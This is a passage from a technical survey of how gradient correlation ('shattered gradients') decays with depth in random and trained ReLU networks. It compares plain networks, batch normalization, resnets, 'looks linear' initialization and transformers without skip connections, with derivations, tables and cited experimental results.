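where θ′ is the angle after the layer. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, trace it to the arc-cosine kernels of Cho and Saul (2009), a family of formulas for the average product of two neurons' responses when the weights are random. The ReLU values themselves give the angle rule. Replacing each value by 1 or 0, for active or inactive, gives the co-active fraction.

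Applying the rule repeatedly to two orthogonal inputs gives the following values.

| Layer | Angle entering the layer | Co-active fraction | Layer factor | Gradient correlation through this depth | Theorem's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90° | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 71° | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 60° | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 31° | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.034 | 0.001 |
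| 24 | 17° | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.0055 | 0.00000006 |

After three layers, the actual correlation differs modestly from the theorem's value, but after 24 layers it is about 90,000 times as large. It is still close to zero, so gradients at orthogonal inputs become nearly unrelated, though their correlation decays by a different law from the theorem's.

### Polynomial decay in plain networks

For small angles the rule simplifies to θ′ ≈ θ − θ²/3π, so the angle at layer ℓ approaches 3π/ℓ as depth grows. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, prove the equivalent result for cosines, that 1 − cos θ approaches 9π²/2ℓ². They also point out that the work introducing the weight variance 2/N did not examine correlations between inputs.

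At layer ℓ, the factor 1 − θ/π is then about 1 − 3/ℓ, so the product over L layers falls in proportion to 1/L³. At large depth, doubling the number of layers divides the gradient correlation by about eight, whereas under the theorem's exponential law it would square the correlation.

The neural tangent kernel offers an independent check. It measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output at another. In the recursion used by Hayou and colleagues, each layer multiplies the kernel by the layer factor and adds the covariance of that layer's outputs. For a single input the factor is 1, so if we scale the outputs to variance 1, the kernel grows by about 1 per layer and reaches roughly L after L layers. For two different inputs with a factor of 1/2 at every layer, the kernel would level off at 2, because 2/2 + 1 = 2. The ratio of the second kernel to the first would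 therefore go to zero with depth.

Hayou and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks with this initialization the ratio instead approaches a constant between 0 and 1. The factors 1 − 3/ℓ lead to such a constant. A kernel of L/4 loses 3/4 at each layer and gains 1, so it grows by 1/4 per layer and the ratio is 1/4. Their theorem is consistent with the cubic law but rules out exponential decay.

Balduzzi and colleagues, who make the quarter assumption, also report evidence against it in plain networks. They measured activity in 100 random fully connected networks with 100 neurons per layer. On average, neurons were active for half of the inputs. Without batch normalization, the co-active fraction rose with depth, as in the table. By layer 50 of an unnormalized network, each neuron was active either for all the inputs or for none. This happens when the vectors for different inputs point in almost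 the same direction.

With batch normalization, the co-active fraction stayed at a quarter, and Balduzzi and colleagues state that their assumption then holds on average. The theorem therefore describes normalized networks well and unnormalized networks poorly, even though its proof seems to apply most directly to unnormalized ones.

Biases slow the loss of correlation further if the weights are also smaller. Hayou and colleagues show that with random biases and a weight variance below 2/N, the angle between two inputs shrinks exponentially with depth. The layer factors then approach 1 so quickly that their product converges to a positive number. Gradients at different inputs therefore stay correlated at any depth, but they vanish. For example, with weight variance 1/N, the variance of the gradient halves at each layer, so after 20 layers a typical gradient has a thousandth of its original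 size. Vanishing and shattered gradients are separate problems, and fixing one may cause the other.

### What centring does

Mean-centring brings the fraction of neurons that are co-active (active for both inputs in a pair) back to a quarter by removing the component that all the activation vectors share. For a large batch of nearly orthogonal inputs, the typical cosine between two activation vectors after one wide ReLU layer is about 0.32, because the vectors share a nonzero mean. Subtracting this mean brings the typical cosine back to about zero, so a quarter of the next layer's neurons are co-active and the covariance halves again.

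Centring also drives close inputs apart. Subtracting the average shortens two vectors but leaves the distance between them unchanged. In the same example, their squared length falls to 1 − 1/π, or about 68%, of its previous value, so a small angle between them grows by about 21%. This growth compounds across layers, and at a constant rate an angle of 0.01 radians would become about half a radian after 20 layers. Two almost identical inputs eventually become as far apart in angle as a typical pair, and from then on each layer halves their gradient correlation.

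This calculation assumes orthogonal inputs, and the points on a grid of single numbers are not orthogonal, but it suggests why the derivative of the centred 24-layer model differs even between neighbouring grid points. It also separates two conditions that the word "depth" conflates: stacking layers, which lets small differences accumulate, and centring, which makes them grow.

### Two nearly identical inputs in a plain network

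Saliency maps raise the question of what happens between an image and a slightly altered copy of it. Since the theorem covers only typical pairs, it gives no direct answer. For plain ReLU layers, the angle rule does. If two inputs start at a small angle θ₀, the gradient correlation after L layers is approximately

1 / (1 + Lθ₀/3π)³.

In a plain random network with 24 layers, the gradients at two inputs 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) apart still have a correlation of 0.5. At 0.01 radians, the correlation is 0.93. Smilkov and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to a photograph. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and a typical value is one half, this noise turns the image vector by about 0.02 radians, and the gradient correlation in the same network would be about 0.86. Strong fluctuations over such a short distance therefore require something this network lacks, such as normalization,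 far greater depth or trained weights.

At very small angles, the formula gives a correlation of about 1 − Lθ₀/π, so gradients with variance 1 have an average squared difference of 2Lθ₀/π. In Brownian motion, the average squared difference between two points is also proportional to the distance between them. At these angles, the gradient of a deep plain network therefore still resembles brown noise, as it does with a single hidden layer, but the average squared difference is L times as large.

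This linear growth fits Hanin and Rolnick's result from the previous section that the number of linear regions along a line grows in proportion to the number of neurons. A network with ten times as many layers has about ten times as many borders between regions along the line. The distance over which the gradient loses its correlation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/L, not exponentially.

### Corrections for finite width

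All of these formulas treat the layers as infinitely wide. In a real network, each layer has random fluctuations, and Jakub and Nica show that they add up. For small angles and wide layers, their approximation is

ln sin² θ′ ≈ ln sin² θ − 2θ/3π − 2/n,

where n is the width. The last term is absent from the infinite-width rule. Because it does not shrink with the angle, it eventually dominates, and the angle then falls exponentially instead of as 1/ℓ. Jakub and Nica compared a slightly more exact version of this formula with 5,000 random networks of width 256, starting from an angle of 0.1. It predicted the average over 30 layers more accurately than the infinite-width rule did.

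For the networks in the one-dimensional experiment, with 200 neurons per layer, the two terms are equal at an angle of about 0.047 radians. The angle between two orthogonal inputs takes roughly 130 layers to shrink to that size. After 24 layers, the extra term has made the angle only about 7% smaller, so the table above is still reasonably accurate at that depth. In much deeper networks, the vectors align faster and the layer factors approach 1 sooner. If the factors still describe the gradient there, the gradient correlation should level off at a small positive value instead of continuing to fall as 1/L³.

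Neurons in the same layer also stop being independent. For a single input scaled to length 1, *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* gives the covariance between the squared outputs of two neurons in a ReLU layer as (1 + 5/n)^ℓ − 1, where n is the width and ℓ is the depth. This is zero in an infinitely wide network, but at width 64 it reaches about 0.83 after eight layers. Averages over a layer therefore vary more than the infinite-width theory assumes, and formulas that replace them with fixed numbers become less reliable for any particular network.

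### Random networks as rough functions

More recent theory describes the whole function that a random network computes, not just pairs of inputs. *Spectral Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues, 2024) treats an infinitely wide network as a random function on a sphere, which amounts to scaling all inputs to the same length. The covariance of the outputs at two inputs is κ(κ(…κ(cos θ)…)), with one application of κ per layer. For ReLU without biases, κ is the angle rule above, and its slope at cos θ is the layer factor, 1 − θ/π. By the chain rule, the slope of the nested expression is the product of the layer factors, so differentiating the output covariance gives the decay of the gradient correlation.

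Di Lillo and colleagues sort activation functions by the slope of κ at 1, where the two inputs coincide:

- If the slope is below 1, the random function approaches a constant as depth grows, and its derivatives vanish exponentially.
- If the slope is above 1, as for the S-shaped function tanh, the derivatives grow exponentially and the function becomes increasingly chaotic.
- If the slope is exactly 1, as for ReLU, the function approaches a constant, but its derivative keeps its size.

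A random function on an ordinary sphere can be split into wave patterns of increasing degree, where a higher degree means finer detail. At depth 80, patterns up to degree 1 accounted for 99% of the variance of a ReLU network, whereas a tanh network needed degrees above 1,500. But the ReLU network still had some fine detail, which became finer with depth. Covering 99.99% of its variance took patterns up to degree 14 at depth 1 and up to degree 59 at depth 80. A deep random ReLU network is therefore nearly flat, with a small amount of increasingly fine detail that carries much of the gradient.

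Di Lillo and colleagues interpret the fine structure as isolated spikes that cover a negligible part of the sphere. This is hard to reconcile with their own infinite-width limit, in which the gradient has the same normal distribution at every point, so steep places cannot be rare. Low ripples across the whole sphere fit the formulas better. The outputs at two unrelated inputs typically differ by about 3π/L, and the gradient changes over distances of the same order, so the ripples would keep the same slope as their height and width both shrink in proportion to 1/L.

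The spectral analysis in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (2020) supports the earlier estimate of how roughness grows. It proves that, in networks with three or more layers, the strength of wave patterns of degree k falls as k^(−d−2), where d is the number of input values. Depth changes only the constant in front, which grows linearly with L. The gradient's average squared difference over very short distances also grows linearly with L.

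Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2025), in *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, study contours, the sets of inputs at which the output has a given value u. On an ordinary sphere, the average length of a contour is

2π · κ′(1)^(L/2) · e^(−u²/2),

where κ′(1) is the slope at 1. For tanh the length grows exponentially with depth. For ReLU it does not depend on depth, and the average length of the zero contour is 2π, the same as for a linear function.

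Zero contours can become more complex with depth even though their average length over random networks stays at 2π. A deep ReLU network's output is nearly constant, so in most random networks it never reaches zero and there is no zero contour. These networks add nothing to the average, so the contours in the few remaining networks must get longer with depth.

Networks built from step functions, which jump from 0 to 1, are even rougher. Their contours are fractal, with infinite average length, and fill the space more densely as depth increases. These networks are relevant to ReLU because the derivative of a ReLU is a step function. Di Lillo and colleagues warn that training can change the geometry of a random network. They also consider the "lazy" regime, where training barely moves the weights of a very wide network and the neural tangent kernel describes the result. They report that ReLU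 networks in this regime also have fractal contours, but leave the proof to later work.

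## How skip connections and batch normalization change the loss of correlation

Batch normalization affects gradient correlation in two opposite ways. It subtracts the batch average from the values passing through a neuron, which in a feedforward network drives inputs apart until their gradients are unrelated. It also divides those values by their standard deviation, which in a resnet shrinks the contribution of each new layer and slows the loss of correlation. Nearly all the theory below concerns networks with random, untrained weights.

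### Batch normalization without skip connections

Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a deep feedforward network without normalization wastes most of its neurons, because they are either always active or never active. A neuron that is always active is a linear function, and one that is never active contributes nothing. Batch normalization keeps most neurons active for about half of the inputs, but it also holds the co-active fraction at a quarter, and at that fraction each layer halves the gradient correlation.

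Balduzzi and colleagues plotted which neurons were active along an ordered row of inputs. In both deep normalized feedforward networks and normalized resnets, neurons were active for about half of the inputs. Neurons in the feedforward networks switched on and off after short runs of inputs, whereas many in the resnets kept the same state over long runs, even in deep layers.

This account treats batch normalization as a fixed rescaling. But during training, each output also depends on the other examples in the batch, through the batch mean and variance. Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) include this dependence for very wide feedforward networks in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, and find that the squared length of the gradient grows exponentially with depth. With ReLU and large batches, it grows by a factor of π/(π − 1), or about 1.467, per layer.

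The same number follows from the previous section, where centring increased a small angle between two inputs by about 21% per layer, so the squared angle grew by a factor of 1.467. A large derivative means that a small difference between inputs grows as it passes through the network, so exploding gradients and the separation of nearby inputs describe the same process.

In the formulas of Yang and colleagues for ReLU and large batches, each layer multiplies the covariance between the gradients of two unrelated batches by about 0.733, exactly half of 1.467. The correlation therefore also halves at each layer, even when the gradient flows through the batch statistics.

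No choice of weight variance removes the explosion. A linear activation function minimizes it, with a growth factor of (B − 2)/(B − 3) for batches of B examples, or about 1.016 for B = 64, but a linear network with batch normalization can still react chaotically to its input. Yang and colleagues fed such a network two batches of 64 points that differed in a single point. That point changed the batch's mean and variance, and therefore how the network normalized all the other points, so the two batches became less alike with depth. Saliency maps usually come from networks with fixed normalization statistics, where one input can't affect another in this way.

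On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, ReLU networks deeper than about 50 layers could not be trained at any batch size. At 50 layers, the gradient's length is predicted to grow about 14,000-fold. Networks of 10 to 50 layers did train, because a single update enlarged the weights of the layers with the largest gradients, and batch normalization then scaled those gradients down. Yang and colleagues blame exploding gradients for the failure of deeper networks, whereas Balduzzi and colleagues blame shattering. Both effects occur in the same networks and have the same cause, so we can't tell from the depth limit alone which one prevents training.

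Orthogonal weight matrices, which only rotate or reflect a vector, can prevent the explosion. In *Towards Training Without Depth Limits*, Meterez, Immer and colleagues (2023) prove that with these weights and linear activations, the gradients stay bounded at any depth, while the activation vectors for a batch become closer to orthogonal as depth increases. The proof omits the centring step and requires linearly independent inputs. In their experiments, the gradients did explode when a batch contained repeated images. Their intuitive explanation is that a tiny change would make the repeated images distinct, and the network would then turn them into orthogonal vectors, so its output would change greatly in response to such a small change in the input.

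### What a skip connection does by itself

A skip connection carries part of the gradient past the ReLUs, and this part is the same for all inputs. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate its effect for the layer

x_ℓ = x_{ℓ−1} + W_ℓ ReLU(x_{ℓ−1}),

with N neurons per layer and weights of variance 2/N. The term with the ReLU is the residual branch. Real resnets usually have two or more weight matrices per branch, but adding a second one makes no essential difference to the analysis.

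The path counting of the previous section carries over, except that a path can now either go through the neurons of a layer or skip the layer. Consider all the paths that go through a particular set of k layers and skip the rest. Their number of active neurons per layer is N/2, so together they contribute (N/2)^k × (2/N)^k = 1 to the variance of the gradient. For two typical inputs, a quarter of the neurons are co-active, and the contribution to the covariance is (N/4)^k × (2/N)^k = 1/2^k. There are C(L, k) ways to choose k of the L layers, so

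variance = Σ C(L, k) = 2^L,

covariance = Σ C(L, k) / 2^k = (3/2)^L,

and the correlation is (3/4)^L. Put more simply, each layer multiplies the variance by 1 + 1 and the covariance by 1 + ½.

For 100 layers, the correlation is about 3 × 10⁻¹³. This is far more than the 8 × 10⁻³¹ of a feedforward network under the same assumptions, but still effectively zero. The gradient's variance also grows to about 10³⁰. Multiplying each layer's output by 1/√2 stops this growth, but it scales the variance and the covariance equally, so the correlation stays at (3/4)^L.

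Balduzzi and colleagues report that both problems appear in practice. But the exponential rate probably overstates the loss of correlation, because the co-active fraction does not stay at a quarter without normalization. In a wide unnormalized resnet, each layer averages the cosine between two inputs with the larger cosine that a ReLU layer would produce. The inputs therefore still align with depth, at roughly half the speed of a feedforward network. For inputs that start orthogonal, the gradient correlation is about 0.001 after 100 layers and decays in proportion to 1/L³. Skip connections alone therefore slow the loss of correlation but do not prevent it.

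### How batch normalization shrinks each layer's share

The result for plain skip connections is a special case of a simple rule. Suppose the residual branch of a layer supplies a share s of the variance of the sum. The skipped part keeps its full covariance and the branch keeps half, so the layer multiplies the gradient correlation by

(1 − s) + s/2 = 1 − s/2.

A feedforward layer has s = 1 and a factor of 1/2, while an unnormalized residual layer has s = 1/2 and a factor of 3/4. A deep network preserves correlation only if s is small, and batch normalization on the residual branch makes it small automatically.

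Balduzzi and colleagues show this for the layer

x_ℓ = x_{ℓ−1} + β W_ℓ ReLU(BN(x_{ℓ−1})),

where BN is batch normalization and β is a fixed factor. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had introduced such a factor in 2016, after finding that values between 0.1 and 0.3 made training more stable.

Because of the normalization, every branch adds the same amount of variance, β², however large its input is. If the signal starts with variance 1, it has variance

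v_ℓ = β²(ℓ − 1) + 1

when it reaches branch ℓ. The branch divides it by √v_ℓ, so the gradient through the branch shrinks by the same factor. Each layer therefore multiplies the gradient's variance by 1 + β²/v_ℓ, which equals v_{ℓ+1}/v_ℓ. In the product over all layers, everything cancels except the last term. With β = 1, for example, the factors are 2/1, 3/2, 4/3 and so on, and their product up to L/(L − 1) is L. In general,

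variance = β²(L − 1) + 1.

The branch contributes half as much to the covariance, so the factors there are 1 + β²/(2v_ℓ). The square of such a factor is approximately 1 + β²/v_ℓ, so the covariance grows roughly as the square root of the variance. The correlation is then approximately

1 / √(β²(L − 1) + 1).

For 100 layers and β = 0.1, the variance is 1.99, the covariance is about 1.41 and the correlation is 0.71. For β = 1, the variance is 100, the covariance is about 11.3 and the correlation is 0.11. Balduzzi and colleagues simplify the correlation to 1/(β√L), which is accurate only when β²L is much larger than 1. For β = 0.1 and 100 layers, the simplified formula gives 1.0, although they also report the correct value of 0.7. With fewer layers at the same β, it gives impossible correlations above 1.

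The following values come from multiplying the exact factors, assuming typical inputs at every layer. The last row is for a network where each layer has the share 1/L.

| Network | Share of the variance added by layer ℓ | Correlation after 10 layers | Correlation after 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 1 | 0.001 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Resnet without batch normalization | 1/2 | 0.06 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
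| Resnet with batch normalization, β = 1 | 1/(ℓ + 1) | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Resnet with batch normalization, β = 0.1 | 1/(ℓ + 100) | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Equal small shares | 1/L | 0.60 | 0.61 |

With β = 0.1, the correlation hardly falls until the number of layers approaches 1/β² = 100. It is still about 0.30 after 1,000 layers.

The derivation treats batch normalization as a rescaling and accounts for centring only by assuming that a quarter of the neurons are co-active. It ignores the gradient's dependence on the rest of the batch, which makes no difference when the batch statistics are fixed but is an approximation for gradients computed in training mode.

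The one-dimensional model agrees with the theory, at least qualitatively. Balduzzi and colleagues computed the derivative of a normalized 50-layer resnet along the grid of 256 inputs. The derivative's autocorrelation lay between those of brown and white noise, whereas the derivative of the equivalent feedforward network was indistinguishable from white noise. With β = 0.1, the resnet's derivative resembled brown noise.

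### Nearly identical inputs

The theorems cover pairs of unrelated inputs, but the difference between the architectures is even larger for an image and a slightly altered copy. In a normalized feedforward network, centring makes the two dissimilar within about 20 layers.

In a normalized resnet, each layer adds to the difference between the inputs only in proportion to its share, and the shares shrink with depth. For β = 1, a rough calculation gives about 2.4-fold growth over 100 layers. An angle of 0.02 radians, the earlier estimate for barely visible noise on a photograph, therefore grows to about 0.05 radians, and the gradients at the two inputs keep a correlation above 0.9. By this estimate, the gradient of a random 100-layer resnet is fairly stable under tiny changes to the input, even though its gradients at unrelated inputs have a correlation of only 0.11.

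Skip connections can add linear regions, so this stability does not come from having fewer of them. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) compared networks with five hidden layers of four neurons each, and found that those with two added skip connections consistently had more linear regions than those without, even before training. These networks are tiny, so the finding may not extend to image classifiers, but it fits the rule that gradient correlation depends on how much of the gradient changes at each border between regions. A branch that contributes a small share of the gradient causes only small jumps, even if it adds many borders.

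### Layers close to the identity

Equal small shares are possible without batch normalization. Highway networks, which Rupesh Srivastava and colleagues introduced shortly before resnets, mix a layer's input with its output in proportions that the network learns. Balduzzi and colleagues replace these learned proportions with two fixed numbers:

x_ℓ = γ₁ x_{ℓ−1} + γ₂ W_ℓ ReLU(x_{ℓ−1}), where γ₁² + γ₂² = 1.

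The new term contributes a share γ₂² of the gradient's variance, and γ₁² + γ₂² = 1, so the variance stays at 1 and the correlation is (γ₁² + γ₂²/2)^L. If γ₂² = 1/L, the correlation equals (1 − 1/(2L))^L. This approaches 1/√e, or about 0.61, as the network gets deeper, so the correlation no longer decays with depth.

The drawback is that each layer changes its input less as the network gets deeper. In a network with 100 layers, each layer contributes 1% of the variance of its output and passes the other 99% along unchanged. In the limit of infinite depth, every layer is the identity function, and the network still applies only a limited amount of nonlinearity, spread over more layers.

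De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, argue that this closeness to the identity is the main reason deep normalized resnets can be trained. Their analysis of the forward signal matches the calculation above. The variance on the skip path grows in proportion to ℓ, so batch normalization scales down the residual branch of block ℓ by a factor of about √ℓ, and the block's output is mostly its input.

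If this is the main benefit of batch normalization, a network without it should train equally well once its branches are scaled down in some other way. To test this, De and Smith removed batch normalization and put a learnable multiplier at the end of each branch, a method they call SkipInit. They trained versions of Wide-ResNet, a resnet with many filters per layer, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and obtained these test accuracies, where d is the number of residual blocks:

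| Version | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 93.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| Multiplier starts at 0 | 93.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| Multiplier starts at 1/√d | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Multiplier starts at 1 | 93.0% | training failed | training failed |
| No multiplier, sum divided by √2 | 92.4% | 88.9% | training failed |

The last row matters most for shattering. Dividing by √2 keeps the signal's size constant, but the gradient correlation still decays as it does in any unnormalized resnet. The network scaled this way got worse at 100 layers and failed at 1,000, so avoiding exploding values was not enough. A multiplier of 1/√d gives each branch a share of about 1/d. Under the quarter assumption, the correlation then approaches 1/√e, as in the modified highway network.

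De and Smith did not measure gradient correlation, so their experiment supports the shattering account only indirectly. They also found that batch normalization has a separate advantage when training with large batches. On ImageNet, a 50-layer resnet with SkipInit reached 74.9% accuracy with batches of 256 images, compared with 75.0% for batch normalization. With batches of 4,096 images, accuracy was 70.8% with SkipInit and 74.9% with batch normalization.

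Scaling by the square root of the depth has since become common in resnet theory. *ANCRe* (2026) cites De and Smith's result to explain how normalization helps, and still calls residual connections central to deep networks. *On residual network depth* (2025) describes an analysis of very deep linear networks in which the training dynamics have a well-defined limit only if the residual branches shrink as 1/√depth.

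These calculations all assume that the weights in different layers are independent. *Correlated initialization of deep residual networks* (2026) discusses resnets whose initial weights vary smoothly from one layer to the next or, in the extreme case, are the same in every layer. Two different paths can then pass through the same or similar weights, so their products no longer cancel on average, and the formulas for the gradient correlation don't apply.

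### Shattering in convolutional networks

The theorems concern fully connected networks, so Balduzzi and colleagues also measured shattering in convolutional networks on real images. They built feedforward networks and resnets with 2, 4, 10, 24 and 50 layers, all with batch normalization. The resnets had one skip connection for every two convolutional layers. They computed the gradients of the training loss for batches of 256 CIFAR-10 images.

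Their measure of similarity is the effective rank of the matrix Δ whose columns are the input gradients of the images in a batch:

r(Δ) = tr(ΔᵀΔ) / ‖Δ‖₂².

The effective rank of a matrix of gradients is the sum of the gradients' squared lengths divided by the largest squared length the matrix can produce from a vector of length 1. For two gradients of length 1, it is 2/2 = 1 if they are identical and 2/1 = 2 if they are perpendicular. A batch of similar gradients therefore has a low effective rank. Dividing by the effective rank of a random matrix of the same size gives the relative effective rank, which is close to 1 when the gradients look like white noise.

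Averaged over 30 batches, the relative effective rank rose much faster with depth in the feedforward networks than in the resnets, and a smaller β slowed the rise further. Balduzzi and colleagues also grouped images with similar gradients and plotted the covariances between all pairs. The groups were visible in both two-layer networks. At 50 layers, they had disappeared in the feedforward network but were still visible in the resnet with β = 0.1.

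They then averaged the gradients over each batch and compared the length of this average with the spread of the individual gradients. The ratio of length to spread fell much faster with depth in the feedforward networks, because unrelated gradients largely cancel when averaged. Training relies on these averages, so shattering weakens the training signal relative to the noise.

This is good evidence that skip connections make gradients at different images more alike, but it doesn't test the predicted rates. The theorems describe the correlation over random draws of the weights, whereas the effective rank measures similarity across images within one network. The loss also depends on each image's label, which may explain some of the similarity. Because the images in a batch are unrelated, the experiment does not measure how the gradient changes between an image and a slightly altered copy.

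### Starting with a linear network

The gradients of a linear network cannot shatter, but the network can only learn linear functions. The "looks linear" initialization of Balduzzi and colleagues therefore starts a ReLU network as a linear function that can become nonlinear during training.

It uses concatenated ReLUs, which give two outputs, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), for each value x. If the next layer's weights for these two outputs are W and −W, the layer computes

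W ReLU(x) − W ReLU(−x) = Wx.

For example, x = −3 gives the outputs 0 and 3, and weights of 2 and −2 turn them into −6, which equals 2 × (−3). The network stays linear, and the gradients at any two inputs have a correlation of exactly 1, only until the first updates change the two weights by different amounts.

Ordinary random weights almost never have such a structure. *Can an MLP Absorb Its Own Skip Connection Exactly?* (2026) examines a related question, whether a block of neurons can take over the function of its own skip connection. For ReLU, the weights that permit this exactly form a set of measure zero, even in very wide blocks, so a randomly initialized block has essentially no chance of having them.

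Balduzzi and colleagues tested the initialization on CIFAR-10 with networks of up to 198 layers. The networks were thin, with between 8 and 64 filters per layer, which makes it especially hard for gradients to get through. They trained ten networks per setting and compared four types:

- a feedforward network with ordinary ReLUs
- a feedforward network with concatenated ReLUs and ordinary random weights
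- a resnet
- a feedforward network with concatenated ReLUs and the "looks linear" initialization

The two feedforward networks with ordinary random weights got steadily worse with depth. At 198 layers, the one with ordinary ReLUs fell below the 40% accuracy of a linear classifier. The "looks linear" network had no skip connections but performed about as well as the resnet. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that shattered gradients are a large part of why very deep networks are hard to train.

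However, the "looks linear" networks also had orthogonal weights, which their competitors lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shattering. De and Smith note that even deep linear networks are hard to train with ordinary random weights. Linearity at the start is therefore not sufficient, and the orthogonal weights must account for some of the improvement. Using orthogonal weights in all of the feedforward networks would have separated the two effects better.

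### Training without skip connections or normalization

Later methods also control how a deep network treats pairs of inputs at initialization, but with fewer restrictions on its structure. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) introduces one called Deep Kernel Shaping. The kernel is the function that maps the similarity of two inputs to the similarity of their outputs, like κ in the previous section. Its slope determines how quickly the gradient correlation falls, so shaping the kernel also limits shattering. The method's stated purpose, however, is fast training and good performance on new data.

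Deep Kernel Shaping adjusts the initial weights and transforms the activation functions. With it, resnets without normalization trained on ImageNet at speeds comparable to standard resnets and had only slightly lower accuracy on new images. Networks without skip connections achieved similar results only with K-FAC, an optimizer that uses an estimate of the loss function's curvature to rescale each update.

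Skip connections have been harder to remove from transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. In *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023), a standard transformer without them failed to train, and its loss stalled at around 7.5. Modifying the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, made training possible. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the modified networks needed roughly five times as many training steps as ordinary transformers.

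Ji and colleagues trained 24-layer transformers without skip connections by combining orthogonal initial weights, an optimizer that keeps the weight matrices close to orthogonal, and depth-dependent scaling of the attention layers. They kept normalization because they predicted that without it the signal would shrink exponentially with depth. On eight common-sense reasoning tests, the networks averaged 43.5% accuracy, compared with 45.2% for the best version with skip connections.

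They aimed to make the networks easier to store and run with low-precision numbers, and did not measure gradient correlation. The best optimizer was also slow, completing 1.70 training steps per second, compared with 4.77 for an ordinary transformer with a standard optimizer. A faster alternative reached 4.60 steps per second but ended with a higher training loss.

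## What makes gradients noisier or cleaner in trained image classifiers

The theory of gradient correlation describes networks with random weights, but people compute saliency maps from trained ones. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training and left its effect on training as an open problem. Later studies have measured all three kinds of noise in trained image classifiers, though each used its own networks. A design choice that reduces one kind of noise can leave another unchanged or increase it.

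### How training changes the gradient near an image

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked how stable the gradient around an image was during training. They added random noise of up to 8 brightness steps to every pixel value and computed the cosine between the gradients at the original image and the noisy copy. Their measure, gradient alignment, is the average of this cosine over many images. It is 1 if the gradient keeps its direction and about 0 if the two gradients are perpendicular.

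This measure averages over images in one network, whereas gradient correlation averages over random weights. It also uses the gradient of the training loss, which is the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients minus the gradient of the correct class's logit. The direction of this gradient changes a little when the class probabilities change, so even a linear classifier with ten classes can have an alignment slightly below 1.

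An untrained 18-layer resnet for CIFAR-10 had an alignment of 0.85. The noise rotates a typical image vector by about 0.04 radians, so this alignment roughly fits the earlier estimate that random normalized resnets have fairly stable gradients. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also prove that in a random network with one convolutional layer and very many filters, the alignment is at least 0.5, however strong the noise. This bound is the layer factor for two inputs at a right angle.

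They then trained the resnet adversarially, meaning on images altered to raise the loss, using either the PGD or the FGSM attack. PGD takes ten small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. With PGD, the alignment declined gradually during training. FGSM changes every pixel value once, by the full 8 brightness levels, in the direction given by the sign of its derivative. With FGSM, the alignment rose to 0.95, above its starting value, then fell to 0.05 within one epoch, around epoch 23.

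At the same moment, accuracy against the single-step FGSM attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, and accuracy against a multi-step attack fell from 40.1% to zero. A single step is sure to find the worst image within the permitted range only if the gradient is constant across that range. Training had produced weights for which the gradient changed so quickly that the single-step attack stopped working.

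The same collapse occurred in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, which is small enough to inspect. One filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that compares each pixel with its surroundings. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this filter to zero, the alignment rose from 0.08 back to its pre-collapse value of 0.71.

The reason is the number of co-active positions. For a network with a single filter and equal output weights, the alignment is

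A₁₂ / √(A₁ A₂),

where A₁ and A₂ are the fractions of image positions at which the filter is active for the original and for the noisy copy, and A₁₂ is the fraction at which it is active for both. A Laplace filter responds weakly to the smooth areas of a photograph but strongly to noise. Suppose it is active at 2% of the positions in the original and at 50% in the noisy copy, and that half of the original positions stay active. The alignment is then 0.01/√(0.02 × 0.5) = 0.1.

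A Laplace filter like this probably also makes the saliency map grainy, because the gradient contains a copy of the filter at every active position and the filter's weights change sign between the centre and its neighbours. A single learned filter can therefore cause both spatial noise and large differences between the gradients at nearby inputs. In deep networks, however, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

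Training can also directly control how much the input gradient changes near an image. GradAlign adds a penalty to the loss equal to 1 minus the alignment, which is the cosine similarity between the gradients at an image and at a randomly perturbed copy of it. In adversarial training with FGSM, the penalty prevented catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to stronger attacks, but made training about three times as slow as with FGSM alone.

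These numbers all come from adversarial training, which deliberately changes how the network behaves near each image. In *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) examined ordinary training in fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, trained on MNIST. From each of 1,000 test images, they moved up to a distance of 0.2 in 100 random directions that left all the logits unchanged within the starting region. They compared the gradient of the difference between the two largest logits in each linear region they crossed with the gradient at the start, and found that the gradients remained very similar.

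This does not show that training reduced shattering. With pixel values between −1 and 1, moving an image a distance of 0.2 changes each pixel by less than one brightness step on average and turns the image vector by less than 0.01 radians. By the angle rule for plain random networks, an untrained network with three ReLU layers would still have a gradient correlation of about 0.99 over such a small angle. The size of the regions better supports the expectation of Balduzzi and colleagues. Zhang and Wu found that regions around test images were usually wider than those at the boundaries between classes, and they cite a 2018 result by Novak and colleagues that regions near the data are larger than those far from it.

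### How much the maps differ between training runs

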